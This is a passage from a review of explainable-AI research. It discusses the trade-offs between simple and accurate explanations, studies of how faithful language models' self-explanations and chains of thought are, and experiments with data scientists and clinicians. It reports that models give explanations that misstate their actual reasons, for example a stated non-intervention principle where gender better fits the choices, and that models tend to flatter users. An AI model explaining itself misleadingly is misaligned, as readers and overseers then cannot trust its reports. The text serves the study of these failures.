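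It also guarantees an error on only one input, which might never occur in practice. Rao tries to show that the error can be much larger, using a function that assigns "yes" or "no" to every input at random. Rao goes too far in claiming that any explanation noticeably shorter than the full list of answers is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. An explanation could store the right answers for 60% of the inputs and give "no" for all the others. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% in total. Rao's proof works only for explanations up to about 18% as long as the full list. Even for a random function, accuracy improves gradually as an explanation gets longer, much as in the lender's table.

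For models whose output changes smoothly, Rao derives an upper limit on how long an explanation has to be. The limit comes from dividing each feature's range into steps and storing one output for every combination. With ten steps per feature, two features give 100 combinations and ten features give ten billion. But this is the worst case, and an explanation of a model that adds up ten weighted features needs only the ten weights.

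Rao's theory also supports using local explanations such as LIME's. For a given length, the best explanation of a model's behaviour near one input is at least as accurate there as the best explanation of the whole model, because the whole-model explanation could also be used locally. However, the reader learns less about the model's behaviour on other inputs.

All these results treat an explanation as a function that imitates the model. A feature attribution method such as SHAP instead divides the difference between one forecast and the average among the input features. It can do this exactly and isn't meant to reproduce other forecasts, so neither Rudin's argument nor Rao's theorem implies that it must be wrong. Rao also uses program length to measure the mental effort of understanding a function, but tested no readers. Results from Lage and colleagues cast doubt on that measure, because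 defining a concept once and then using its name slowed people down, even though it can make a text shorter.

Users can partly address Rudin's point about not knowing which tenth of explanations are wrong. For the case at hand, they can compare the explanation's output with the model's and discard the explanation if the two differ. This check doesn't help with a new case on which nobody has run the model, and it doesn't catch explanations that match the model's output but name the wrong features.

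Rudin gives a real example of the second problem. US courts use COMPAS, a commercial system, to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that the model could depend on race even if COMPAS does not use it, because COMPAS uses age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A more detailed model could have matched the scores better without showing which features COMPAS uses.

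Rüping proposed a way to tell readers where a simplification fails. A simple model covers most cases, and a short description marks the regions where a more complex model is used instead. The user limits how many cases may fall in those regions. In a test on songs from Garageband.com, the description used ten keywords and the limit was 5%, but the simple and combined models disagreed on 14.7% of songs. Many different songs looked the same when described by so few keywords, so the method could not separate the exceptions precisely enough. Because the warning about where an explanation fails must also be simple, it can be inaccurate too.

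### Models that are their own explanation

Rudin proposes using models simple enough to serve as their own explanations, such as a short list of rules, instead of explaining a model separately. The explanation is then perfectly accurate, and the remaining question is how much predictive accuracy one loses by using a simpler model.

Often it is very little, in Rudin's view, if the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income. One rule list predicts that a person will be arrested within two years in any of three situations:

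- They are 18 to 20 years old and male.
- They are 21 to 23 and have two or three earlier offences.
- They have more than three earlier offences.

According to Rudin, this list predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information. With so many entries to type, clerks who mistype 1% of them will make an error on more than half of all COMPAS forms.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved predictive accuracy much more by reading the interpretable models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them.

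In experiments with 18 data sets and four learning algorithms, Rüping also found that a model could often be made much simpler with little loss of performance, since standard algorithms aren't designed to look for the most compact model. However, there was no formula for how much a model could be simplified, so the only way to find out was to try many settings.

This evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful features. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but argues that researchers can still build some interpretability into such models. Nobody has a list of rules that does what a large language model does, so understanding one still requires separate explanations. Even a model that is its own explanation may be unreadable. Lage and colleagues remark that hardly anyone would find a decision tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with five.

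Even a short, transparent model doesn't help people with every task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments in which 3,800 people saw models that behaved identically but differed in how many features they used and whether people could see inside them. People who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when this would have helped them. Transparency also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes.

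Inaccurate explanations can't be the reason, because people could see exactly how the transparent models worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people had too much information to deal with. Someone working through a formula for house prices may not think about the leaking roof that the formula ignores. On this account, people who spend time understanding the model have less time for the case. A warning that a case is unusual may be more useful than the formula to someone who has to catch errors.

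The result also limits what one can conclude from forward simulation, because the same explanation can help people predict a model's output and hinder them in judging the model. An explanation that scores well on prediction may therefore be the wrong choice when people need to judge the model.

### Setting accuracy and understandability separately

*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds the best explanation for the levels of accuracy and understandability the user chooses. It explains image classifiers using concepts that people can name, such as "bed" or "pillow". Each explanation first gives every concept a value for the image, then adds up the weighted values to predict the classifier's output.

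The user sets how accurate the explanation must be by requiring it to match either the classifier's scores for all classes or only the class it predicts. The user also chooses how to express the concepts, which affects how easy the explanation is to understand. The easiest option records only whether an object is present, the next gives a probability, and the hardest allows any number. Ramaswamy and colleagues limited each explanation to 16 or 32 concepts, because earlier work had found that people can't realistically reason with many more.

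They applied the method to a scene-recognition network and measured the average distance between the explanation's scores and the network's. A lower distance means a closer match. The table leaves out the middle option, probabilities.

| The explanation tries to match | Concepts expressed as | Indoors or outdoors | 16 types of scene | Individual scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | Any number | 0.93 | 1.26 | 2.20 |
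| All scores | Present or absent | 4.20 | 2.95 | 4.12 |
| The chosen class | Any number | 15.08 | 9.81 | 23.80 |
| The chosen class | Present or absent | 7.13 | 12.59 | 60.43 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations become less accurate as they become more understandable. The first two rows support this, since the match gets worse in all three columns when the concepts are only present or absent. The other two rows are mixed, and the result is reversed for indoor and outdoor scenes. Probabilities don't fit the pattern either, because when the explanation had to match all scores for indoor and outdoor scenes, using probabilities gave a distance of 6.79, worse than the option that is supposed to be easier to understand.

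The options also differ in the source of their concept values, not only in readability. The two harder options calculate these values from the network's internal features, whereas the easiest one uses labels that people attached to the photos. The easiest option therefore doesn't take into account what the network detected in the image, and this alone could explain part of its worse match.

More importantly, a closer match doesn't mean the concepts are the right ones. To explain the class "bedroom", the easiest version that matched all scores gave the most weight to "bed", "building" and "pillow", with "building" counting against a bedroom. The hardest version, which should be more accurate, used "wardrobe", "pitcher" and "flag". Ramaswamy and colleagues note that an unrestricted number can carry information about things other than the concept it is named after. The value called "flag" may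 help reproduce the network's scores without having much to do with flags. If so, a reader who takes the name literally would learn something false from the explanation with the closer match.

Two versions typically shared only one or two of the ten most important concepts for a class. Nobody asked readers whether they found any version easier to understand, so *UFO* demonstrates a trade-off only between two formal definitions. Whether people face the same trade-off would depend on how well they read these explanations.

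### Does understanding require truth?

Short explanations of a complex model may provide understanding even if every one of them is wrong somewhere. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that falsehoods often provide understanding in science. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No gas is like that, but the law makes it easy to see how pressure, volume and temperature depend on each other, which would be hard to see in a complete description of every molecule.

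In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher applies this idea to simple models used to explain black boxes. One objection, close to Rudin's, is that the simple model works completely differently from the original and so merely rationalises its behaviour. Fleisher answers that scientific models also work differently from what they represent. They leave some things out and distort others on purpose, and people still learn from them.

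Carvalho and colleagues defend simplification on different grounds. They distinguish theories that require an explanation to be correct from theories that require it to be good for a particular audience, and prefer the second kind for AI. They think an explanation should help its audience understand the reasoning behind a decision, rather than give the most correct answer. But nobody can understand that reasoning from a false account of it. The amount of detail and the wording can depend on the audience, but the account of what the model did still has to be true.

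They also rank the preference for one or two main causes, which Miller's review describes, above truthfulness, but only because the whole truth would be too long. Leaving out minor causes doesn't require stating false ones, so in Kulesza and colleagues' terms it makes an explanation less complete but not necessarily less sound. The preference for explanations that agree with existing beliefs, however, can conflict directly with the truth.

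Elgin's argument justifies only some simplifications. The ideal gas law is useful because, at ordinary pressures, its false assumptions make little difference to the question people use it for. Physicists know that it fails for a gas that is about to condense, because the attraction between molecules then matters. A simplified explanation of a model likewise helps only if it is true about what matters to the reader's question.

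The misleading rules that Lakkaraju and Bastani showed to law students fail this test. The students wanted to know whether the model was fit for use, so the rules had to be accurate about the model's use of race. The same rules are a good idealisation for someone who only wants to predict the next bail decision.

People who ask about the same decision can need different information. Carvalho and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a mortgage. The applicant may want to know the two main reasons, while a court may require a list of every factor. The shorter explanation would suit the applicant but be incomplete for the court. The two readers also have very different amounts of time, so a bank does better to write two explanations than one compromise.

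Readers also need to know that they are looking at a simplification. Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", since "explanation" implies a description of the model's own calculation. Rüping likewise warned that "nothing is more misleading than correctly understanding a false model".

Average accuracy doesn't show which cases a simplified explanation gets wrong. Suppose the lender chooses the explanation with three features, which matches the model in 92% of cases and gives readers the best overall result. If 10% of applicants are self-employed and all the mismatches are in this group, the explanation is wrong for 80% of self-employed applicants and right for everyone else. Adding a fourth feature to cover them would take every reader slightly longer, but without it the explanation would mislead most self-employed applicants.

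## Tests of the explanations language models give of their own answers

A language model can explain its own answer in prose that anyone can read, whether or not that prose accurately describes the model. This differs from the pattern Carvalho and colleagues expect, in which explanations become easier to understand as they become more accurate.

A language model can explain its answer through a chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out before the answer, or a post-hoc explanation, which is a justification it writes afterwards. In their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call both kinds "highly plausible, questionably faithful". They argue that a model writes its explanation by the same process as any other text, without access to how it produced the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and models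 tend to tell people what they want to hear.

Accuracy tests that delete words from the input may be unreliable. After a deletion, a language model may keep its answer because it relies on general knowledge, or change it because a comma is missing. These are good reasons to be cautious about the tests, but they don't show how inaccurate the explanations are.

### Predicting a model from its own explanation

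In earlier tests, researchers often added a misleading hint to a question and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used counterfactual simulation instead, arguing that newer models are misled by such hints less and less often, so the earlier tests stop being informative.

In one of their tasks, a language model judges from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer, along with the description of a similar patient. It predicts what the first model will answer for the similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

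$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them. It has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 9 / 30, or 30%. A predictor that started at 90% would need to gain only 3 points for the same score.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results of five predictors. They took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven data sets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employee turnover, income, bank marketing and traffic dilemmas. The cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Both came from real data where possible, because invented changes can produce medically implausible patients.

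### How much the explanations helped

Every model's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Explanations from the best models therefore reduced the predictors' total number of mistakes by about a third.

Scores differed widely between tasks. Across all models, the score was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the traffic dilemmas. No model had a negative score overall, but some had negative scores on particular data sets, meaning their explanations made predictions worse there.

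Explanations misled all five predictors in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the leading commercial models. In one traffic dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing a principle of not intervening when equal numbers of people would die. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The four men died in both versions, so gender fits the choices better than the stated principle does. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

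Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal like this could be random. To measure this randomness, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the questions repeatedly. The best possible predictor, which always gave the model's most common answer, would have scored 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were around 35%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

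In the income task, the misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age, so they did not mainly conceal social bias. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task. But in the breast cancer task, tumour severity influenced the answers most, while misleading explanations were most closely linked to radiation therapy.

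Newer models could score higher or lower. Within the Qwen family, larger models scored better, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size, so more capable models won't necessarily explain themselves more accurately.

### Does the link hold by definition?

Mayne and colleagues' study can't show that accurate explanations help readers, because it treats an explanation as accurate to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model. Researchers also test understanding by how well people predict the model. If the same number measures both accuracy and understanding, the two are bound to rise together. Dasgupta and colleagues' framework similarly made consistency part of the definition of accuracy.

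The results are still informative, because the explanations could have been useless for prediction. But an explanation can help with prediction without giving the right reasons, as the misleading bail rules showed.

Mayne and colleagues recognised that any plausible explanation might help, regardless of its source. To test this, they replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average scores for the top three models in each family.

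| Model family | With the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Some differences don't match the other columns exactly because of rounding.)

A model's own explanations helped more in every model family, and the margins of error on the difference exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. This counts against the claim that models have no access at all to how they reach their answers. The Gemma models write no separate reasoning text, so their advantage can't come from having seen it.

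But the advantage is small. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, although it was written without any information about the model in question except its answer. One possible reason is that the explanations mostly convey general knowledge, such as which symptoms point to heart disease. Another is that language models reach answers about such cases in similar ways, so an explanation from one is often roughly accurate about another. The experiment can't show which reason is right, and accuracy would be the cause of the benefit only if the second is.

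A better test would establish an explanation's accuracy without relying on readers. Zaman and Srivastava's altered models would suit this test because the researchers knew which of two explanations was accurate for each model. One could show people either explanation and test whether the accurate one helps them predict the model's answers to new questions. This would apply to language models the approach that Baer and colleagues used with heatmaps.

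### Can language models stand in for human readers?

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) measured understanding without human participants. Small language models read explanations and had to predict the outputs of text classifiers, for instance whether a classifier would label a biography as a dentist's or a surgeon's. The study found that these models can predict well while barely using the explanations.

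The researchers chose the test cases so that half of the classifier's outputs were wrong. A reader who always predicted the true answer would therefore score 50%. Yet on several data sets, readers who knew only the task and the names of the classes scored above 70%, so they must have correctly predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions little.

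Very different explanations could also have the same effect. One method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor". Readers averaged 71.2% with either method. When the researchers replaced the class names with neutral labels, the most successful explanation only revealed which class each label stood for.

Mayne and colleagues subtract the score that readers get without an explanation, so readers who can solve the task themselves don't inflate the results. But when the reader is a model, a low score may mean that it failed to use a helpful explanation. Poché and colleagues tested model readers with at most 15 billion parameters, and larger models may make better use of explanations.

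People may also respond differently from models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* asked 28 people to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of a related answer. With explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With roughly 700 predictions in each condition, a two-point rise could easily be chance, so the explanations may not have helped people predict GPT-4's answers, though they clearly made people feel that they understood it better.

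In the same paper, explanations raised the accuracy of model readers by about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. The comparison with people isn't exact, because the model readers also saw explanations from other models. But when people and a model reader judged the same items, they agreed on only about 60% of yes-or-no predictions, not much more than the 50% expected by chance. A score based on model readers can therefore be a poor guide to how much people will learn.

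### Precise explanations and plausible ones

In an earlier study, *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models behave as a reader would expect from their explanations. They relied on human readers for one of their two tasks. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually sound but would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers a related question.

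The researchers generated up to ten related questions for each explanation. Three annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each question, using common sense to fill gaps. An explanation's precision is the share of these implied answers that match the model's actual answers. For yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision averaged 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were no more precise than post-hoc explanations, although a model writes a chain of thought before giving its answer.

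Nobody predicted the answers without an explanation, so it is unclear how much of this success came from the explanations. But their content mattered. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83% to 38%. Readers also need to know what the model believes, as well as how it reasons. Mayne and colleagues give the example of an explanation that compares the weight of a hummingbird with that of a pea. To predict how the model will compare a pea with a dollar bill, a reader has to guess what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs.

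Chen and colleagues had annotators rate the plausibility of each explanation, meaning how factually correct and coherent it was, and compared these ratings with precision across four explanations of the same question. The correlation was almost zero, at 0.01 or 0.02 depending on the method. The researchers infer that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

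They argue that unreliable ratings can't explain the result, because annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at almost 0.4. But precision was hard to measure. Fewer than 60% of the generated questions could be answered from the explanation, leaving about six per explanation. A score based on six yes-or-no answers is noisy, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. The true correlation between plausibility and precision may therefore be higher than 0.02, but the data provide no evidence that it is high enough for readers to rely on.

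Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, which seems to contradict the 60% agreement in the study with 28 people. The instructions may explain the difference. The annotators had passed an exam and followed strict rules about what an explanation implies, while the 28 people guessed however they liked. Language models may therefore be acceptable substitutes for trained annotators but poor ones for ordinary readers.

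### How people read a chain of thought

A chain of thought looks like a record of how a model reached its answer, and readers may assume that each step depends on the earlier steps it seems to build on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this assumption with reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 school maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted it as dependent on the deleted one.

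They then showed 80 people with university degrees a sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. The participants also saw how the sentence would begin if the right one were missing. They chose correctly 29.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a technical background nor more time on a question helped. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, their shared answer was right 40% of the time. (The abstract gives 42%.)

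One question shows why people did so badly. In the problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the sentence to explain was "Each sprint is 60 meters". The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model began to plan its next step instead. Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that repeats the sprint length, but deleting that sentence changed nothing, presumably because the length also appears in the problem.

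Like the test that removed a bird's wings from a picture, this one counts information as irrelevant if the model can also get it elsewhere. Readers who picked the sentence with the length may have been right about where the model got it. The test also measures what influences the next sentence, which may not be what determines the final answer. People scored 37.8% on the reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on the reasoning from Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 score is worse than guessing, which suggests that people consistently picked sentences with relevant but repeated content.

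Levy and colleagues conclude that people should not take reasoning texts at face value. Their results support this for anyone who wants to know which step led to which, but they don't show that the texts are useless for predicting a model's answers. Mayne and colleagues found that chains of thought also helped their predictors. A text can contain useful clues to a model's behaviour even when people can't follow how the model uses it.

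### Fluent text and tested claims

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether more fluent explanations help readers predict a model's answers. They studied three small, older models that answered questions about short passages. They used an attribution method to find the sentence that most influenced an answer, and inserted it into a fixed template that begins "The model mainly relies on". They also had GPT-4o-mini turn the method's output into a smoother explanation. A language model then used the explanations to predict the models' answers to other questions about the same passage.

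| Explanation | Gain in correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Template with the most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Template with the most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Smoother version by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The model's post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |

The clumsy template beat the fluent version by a wide margin. GPT-4o-mini had to condense everything into one short sentence for the fluent version and may have dropped details that the template quoted in full. The result therefore shows that readable wording can't make up for missing information, but it doesn't show that fluency is harmful.

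Chains of thought helped most, partly because they were accurate about the model that wrote them. But much of the gain came from general information about the passage, since Llama 3's chains of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 points and of predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average. In one example, the follow-up question was about an office, and the chain of thought revealed the answer by stating that the passage didn't mention that office.

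Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) separate fluency from accuracy more clearly in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*. They studied AI agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps. The agents explained the behaviour of three other programs rather than their own. These programs had learnt to play Crafter, a survival game. One looked for diamonds, another collected as many items as possible, and the third avoided attacking monsters. The agents answered questions such as why a program made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

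To measure accuracy, the researchers had a language model use each explanation to make five predictions about how the program would act if something in the game were different. They then made each change and ran the program to check the prediction. A language model also scored the explanations for informativeness and fluency.

| Source of the explanation | Accuracy | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
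| Raw output of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Agent with tools | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Agent that also reviews its draft | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Agent that also tests each claim | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The explanations were almost perfectly fluent but very inaccurate. Having the agent review its own draft didn't help, but having it test each claim did. For example, to test a claim that the program made a pickaxe to gather iron, the agent removed the iron from the game and checked whether the program still made the pickaxe. Testing more than doubled accuracy without making the explanations less informative, so the improvement came from correcting them rather than adding detail. It also increased the number of tokens (pieces of text) used per question from 14,900 to 38,700.

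The comparison somewhat favours the agent that tests its claims, because the final score uses the same kind of test. Kim and colleagues also used no human readers, and they note that a study with people would have to confirm that the gains improve understanding.

They also found that on three common tabular data sets, a language model without any tools could write explanations that scored 0.74, where guessing would give 0.5. It could do this from general knowledge, such as that high glucose indicates diabetes. When the researchers retrained the classifiers without their most important feature, the language model's score fell to 0.60 according to the table of results, or 0.68 according to the text. One of these data sets contains the same diabetes records on which Mayne and colleagues found the largest benefit from explanations, so general medical knowledge may account for part of that benefit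 too.

### Do accuracy and plausibility improve together?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, examines how attempts to make explanations more accurate affect their plausibility. In one study, researchers trained three language models to write chains of thought that scored higher on one of several measures of accuracy. Training on one measure often failed to improve scores on the others. When the researchers read the chains of thought, they found that some training had made the reasoning fit the answer visibly better, while other training had raised the score with little visible change. Sun concludes that plausibility and measured accuracy "need not improve together".

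That conclusion rests on the researchers' own reading of examples, not on ratings from other people. Another study in the thesis provides better evidence. It compared two ways of explaining why a fact-checking model was uncertain about a claim, both of which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted. One method instructed the model to discuss these passages, and the other increased the model's attention to them. The second method produced more accurate explanations by the researchers' measure, but people rated explanations from the first as more helpful. Sun suggests that the second method stuck so closely to fragments of text that it left out context people wanted, which would mean that readers objected to the missing context rather than to accuracy.

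In a third study, by contrast, researchers guided a model's explanations using words and phrases that had influenced its answer. The explanations became more accurate by the researchers' measure, and people rated them slightly higher. The difference between the two results is consistent with the distinction between correcting an explanation and changing how much it includes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people make good decisions, a quality they call actionability. They suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument to examine rather than a report on the model. A doctor, for example, could ask for the evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide alone. This is sensible because the doctor can check the evidence against the patient's records, whether or not it drove the model's output.

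But Herrewijnen and colleagues also want developers, regulators and affected people to use explanations to audit and contest automated decisions. A rejected borrower who wants to know whether a lender's model used their postcode can't find out by judging how good the model's argument is. The explanation has to describe the model accurately, and Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that people can't safely act on one that doesn't.

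## How practitioners and clinicians use explanations

Studies of professionals can show how people use explanations in tasks that resemble their own work, but they can rarely establish that accuracy caused the result. Most use existing explanation methods on real models, where nobody knows exactly how accurate each explanation is.

### When two methods explain one prediction differently

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen methods give conflicting explanations.

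Nearly all the practitioners thought it pointless to compare LIME's numbers directly with SHAP's, since the two mean different things. Instead, they compared the top features, their order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into scores. The simplest is

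$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

where *T*ₐ and *T*ᵦ are the *k* features that each explanation ranks highest. Rank agreement is stricter and counts only features in the same position. If one explanation of a house price lists location, size and condition, and another lists size, location and condition, their feature agreement is 1 but their rank agreement is 1/3.

The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on data about defendants, borrowers, news articles and photos. For a neural network that rated defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photos, LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on large regions, but Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 on single pixels.

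Rank agreement can be too strict, because it counts a word that slips by one place as a complete mismatch. Feature agreement can be too generous. The defendant data had only seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so two random rankings would share 71% of those five on average.

Disagreement between two explanation methods doesn't prove that either is wrong. Plain gradients agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed well with gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The same can happen with a model as simple as 3·*x*₁ + 2·*x*₂. If *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 4, the gradient ranks *x*₁ first (3 against 2), while gradient times input ranks *x*₂ first (8 against 3). Both are exact, but the gradient measures how much the output changes per unit change in a feature, while gradient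 times input measures how much each feature adds to the output.

To find out how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to another 25 people, about half of them from industry and the rest from universities. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input only 7.0%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

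- One method had a better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tables (23%).

None of these reasons involves checking the explanation against the model. People who choose explanations by intuition favour plausible ones, so they would have rejected the accurate explanation that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

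Fourteen of the participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them followed personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested using a measure such as explanation accuracy. (The paper's headline figure of 86% for people without a principled approach refers to 12 of these 14.)

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods a goal when training a model. Practitioners would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations. But agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that either is accurate if the model was trained to produce that agreement.

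### Data scientists who explain away warning signs

Even with a single tool, data scientists can overlook what an explanation shows. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP to explain a set of boosted trees. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature and so needs no separate explanation. The researchers had planted four problems in the data and raised two more through their questions.

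| Problem | What the researchers did | Data scientists who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Set the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Sorted working hours into crude groups | 3 |
| Outdated data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 |
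| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model from 20 of its mistakes | 8 |

Participants missed the four planted problems 75% of the time, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. They still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

The age data show most clearly why accuracy was not enough. The altered data made the model's predictions jump at age 38, and the charts showed this accurately. One participant with the additive model saw the jump, had no idea what caused it, and still concluded, "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another trusted SHAP partly because it was publicly available and so "must be doing something right".

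Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 data scientists. They gave about half of them manipulated charts that showed the least important features as the most important and vice versa. This makes the survey one of the few randomised tests of inaccurate explanations on professionals.

People who saw the manipulated charts had less confidence in the model, but no less confidence in the explanations. Kaur and colleagues find the lower confidence in the model reassuring, since it means that people don't accept a chart merely because it exists. But the models were the same in both groups and only the explanations were worse, so people seem to have blamed the model for a fault in its explanation. The manipulation had no significant effect on whether they voiced suspicions or thought the model ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

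Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe the score on the charts for single predictions, and about half did not understand it at all, often mistaking it for the model's output. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's and with less mental effort. This fits Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models, though the charts also differed in design.

Participants who were more confident in their understanding tended to read the charts more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. But the multiple-choice questions tested only chart reading, for example by asking which feature came third, and judging a model from a chart is harder. Participants with more experience in machine learning were more reluctant to deploy the model.

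### Can an explanation expose a biased model?

Clinicians know much more about their patients than most people know about an unfamiliar data set, so they should be better at spotting a model that uses the wrong evidence. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in a randomised online experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The experiment used written cases and did not observe clinicians using AI on their own patients.

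According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw nine cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers also gave 226 of the clinicians heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used.

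Some of the models were deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how much the models changed their accuracy from this baseline, in percentage points.

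| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

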